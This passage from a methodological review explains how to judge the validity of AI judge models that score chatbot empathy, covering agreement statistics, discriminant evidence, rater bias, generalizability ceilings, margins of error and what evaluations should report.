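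Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9 percent of human verdicts but had a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one-third. However, at that rate, Gemini's kappa would be about 0.77. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out and kappa appears to include. The advice to report kappa is still sound, but both figures should cover the same items.

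Agreement between several judges, like one judge's consistency, does not show that a score measures what it is meant to measure. AlienBench's three judges had an alpha of 0.913, but the scoring treats any feature that a description omits as typical of Earth, so a longer description has more chances to earn points. People recruited online averaged 1.93 on the basic prompt, below all ten models, and Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen suggest this was partly because they wrote less. The judges can agree on the score even if it partly measures length or familiarity with science fiction.

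Adding judges and test items can increase reliability much more than accuracy. Anand scored news summaries first with one judge and 10 articles, then with nine judges and 50 articles. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, while the rank correlation with three experts' judgments rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Convergent evidence shows that different ways of measuring the same quality agree. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure doesn't agree just as well with something else. Suppose a judge model and an expert both rate the same replies for empathy and politeness, with these correlations:

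| | Expert's empathy scores | Expert's politeness scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's empathy scores | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Judge's politeness scores | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The judge's and the expert's empathy scores correlate at 0.50, which is convergent evidence because two very different raters partly agree. Many validation studies would report only this number. But the judge's empathy scores correlate more strongly with the expert's politeness scores, at 0.60, so the discriminant evidence is poor. The judge may be giving replies high empathy scores because they are polite. If the second correlation were 0.20, the 0.50 would be much better evidence that the judge recognises empathy.

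Agreement between measures is stronger evidence of validity when the measures do not share a rater. Hathidara and colleagues' three realism measures mostly ranked the simulated users in the same order, which the researchers take as a sign that the order does not depend on one rubric. But Claude 4 Sonnet supplied the scores for all three, so the agreement might partly reflect how that model tends to score. Measures of word variety, which need no judge, gave a different order.

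Checking whether scores rise with length is an easy way to gather discriminant evidence, because a longer reply is not necessarily more empathetic. In Anand's study, scores for answers to the same question correlated with length at 0.21 to 0.25 on the public benchmarks. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 when judges chose between two answers. These results conflict, and the studies used different tasks and measures, so evaluators should check for a length correlation in their own data. A correlation alone would not prove bias, since a supporter who understands a problem may have more to say about it.

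### Which claims the scores can support

Each kind of rater error threatens some claims and leaves others alone.

| Claim | Example | Rater errors that threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute level | The chatbot averages 4.2 out of 5 for empathy | Leniency, and stretching or squeezing of the scale |
| Ranking | Chatbot A is more empathetic than chatbot B | Preference for one chatbot's style, or different raters for each chatbot |
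| Difference between groups | The chatbot is less empathetic to older patients | Leniency that varies with the group |
| Pass or fail | This reply is safe to send | Leniency near the cut-off, and errors on single replies |

*ProactBench* (2026) tests whether chatbots offer useful help beyond what a user asks for. Its judge, GPT-5.4, had a weighted kappa of 0.50 with crowdworkers. The researchers claim only that the judge is good enough to compare overall pass rates, not that it is interchangeable with people. However, they had only about four human-rated items for each combination of model and situation, too few to measure agreement separately for each model. They therefore could not rule out that the judge was more lenient with some models, which would make the comparison unfair.

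Morabito and colleagues checked for that error when GPT-5 judged work that people had made with GPT and Claude models. GPT-5's scores were 0.33 points higher than the human raters' for work made with GPT models and 0.15 points higher for work made with Claude models. The difference of 0.18 was not significant (p = 0.07), but the estimate was too uncertain to show that GPT-5 treated the two families equally.

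Differences between groups are especially vulnerable to the choice of rater, because a rater's error can look like a finding. In Yao and colleagues' study of medical diagnoses, whether affective empathy varied with the patient's age depended on the judge. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) shows how such an error can arise even with capable judges. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and one of them had been given the wrong destination. When the agents could read one another's messages, the judge's measure of false statements rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which made the error appear to be spreading.

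But the judge also counted correct warnings, such as a planner's remark that the booking record listed the wrong city. Rodrigues had three judges from different companies separate errors that an agent asserted from errors that it only reported. The difference in asserted errors was −0.021 (95 percent confidence interval −0.046 to 0.004), compared with 0.200 when the same judges counted every mention of a wrong fact. Most of the apparent effect therefore came from what the judge had been told to count, though no person has yet checked the new labels.

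An empathy judge could make a similar mistake by counting every mention of a feeling as understanding. The judge would then rate a chatbot as more empathetic toward women if it named more feelings when talking to them, even if it often named the wrong feelings.

For a pass-or-fail decision, the best judge depends partly on whether it is worse to pass a bad answer or fail a good one. GPT-4o mini gave the lowest score for faithfulness on 90 percent of the answers in *MÖVE*, because it required the source to state a claim explicitly. *MÖVE* argues that this strictness may suit public administration, where an unsupported statement can do harm. A crisis service might choose a strict judge for the same reason, without claiming that its scores are more accurate.

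### What more test items cannot fix

Evaluators often respond to noisy results by adding test items, which reduces some errors but not a judge's bias toward a particular chatbot. If a judge adds 0.3 points to chatbot A's scores because of A's style, A's average is 0.3 points too high whether the test has 50 items or 5,000.

Anand calculates the resulting limit from generalizability theory. As the number of items grows, the reliability of a comparison between systems approaches:

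σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(sj)/nⱼ]

As before, σ²(s) is the variance between systems, σ²(sj) is the variance from judges' preferences for particular systems, and nⱼ is the number of judges. With one judge (nⱼ = 1), the ceiling on MT-Bench questions was 0.600, which means σ²(sj) was two-thirds as large as σ²(s).

That figure comes from nine judges, including a deliberately weak model, an older model and a duplicate, so the table also gives results for the six current models alone. The last two columns show how many judges are needed to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common standard, with 30 items and three runs per judge.

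| Questions | One-judge ceiling, nine judges | One-judge ceiling, six judges | Judges needed, nine-judge data | Judges needed, six-judge data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Questions chosen to separate systems | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

Much of the disagreement therefore came from judges that few evaluators would choose today, which supports the objection that weak judges exaggerate the problem. The scoring method also matters. Using MT-Bench's own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers raised the one-judge ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched data.

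When judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each one, the ceiling rose to 0.986. That test had only 11 systems and four judges. An answer also won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first, so evaluators have to run each comparison in both orders. A high ceiling shows that the judges agree, but they could still be wrong.

Anand also estimates the smallest difference between two systems that a test can reliably detect:

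minimum detectable difference ≈ 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ))

Here σ²(δ) is the error variance from generalizability theory. For one judge and MT-Bench's usual 80 questions, the result was 0.54 points on a 0–5 scale. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand found were smaller, with a median of 0.17. The improvements may still be real. The estimate comes from 42 varied systems and includes the weaker judges, whereas many papers compare two versions of the same model, so a judge's preference for a style that both versions share would largely cancel out.

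These studies scored general quality, so the ceilings for empathy could be higher or lower. Estimating the ceilings for an empathy benchmark would require several systems, items and judges.

### What an evaluation should report

Readers can judge a claim about empathy only if they know how the rater might have affected it. An evaluation should report:

- Who or what gave the scores. For a judge model this includes the exact version and settings, and for people their training and their relation to the conversation.
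- The full rubric and instructions, including any scored examples.
- Agreement for each quality separately, with a statistic that suits the claim and the distribution of the scores.
- Results from a second rater on at least a sample of the replies, ideally a judge from another company or a person the benchmark is supposed to represent.
- A margin of error that includes the choice of rater as well as the choice of test items.

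Published papers often omit details of how they used a judge model. In Anand's audit of papers that used a judge model to compare systems, 91 percent named the model, but only 39 percent gave a specific version, 46 percent reported any uncertainty and 20 percent said whether they had repeated the evaluation. These figures come from an automated coder, which applied a stricter standard than a human coder did for what counts as a specific version.

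Separate scores for each quality matter because a large change in one can have little effect on the average. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1, on a ten-point scale, for knowing when not to give advice, but only 0.32 points lower on average across nine qualities. Someone choosing a chatbot for people who mainly want to be heard would need to know about the larger drop.

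Repeated scores also need to be checked for caching. When Anand first asked the judges to score each answer again, the online service returned a stored copy of the earlier response in 99.8 percent of cases, which would have made the judges seem almost perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs with caching turned off, and a test of position bias for any judge that compares pairs.

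It is easiest to overlook the rater when calculating the margin of error. Most careful researchers estimate it by resampling the test items, but this treats the judge as fixed. In Anand's data, this method gave margins of 0.34 to 0.49 points, but the smallest differences one judge could reliably detect were 0.58 to 1.24 points.

Suppose one judge scores chatbot A 0.3 points above chatbot B for empathy, with a margin of error of 0.1 from resampling the items. Two more judges put the difference at 0.1 and −0.1. The average is 0.1, and if the three judges are a sample of those an evaluator might have chosen, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.6. The evaluator can still report that the first judge preferred A, but has no good evidence that other judges would.
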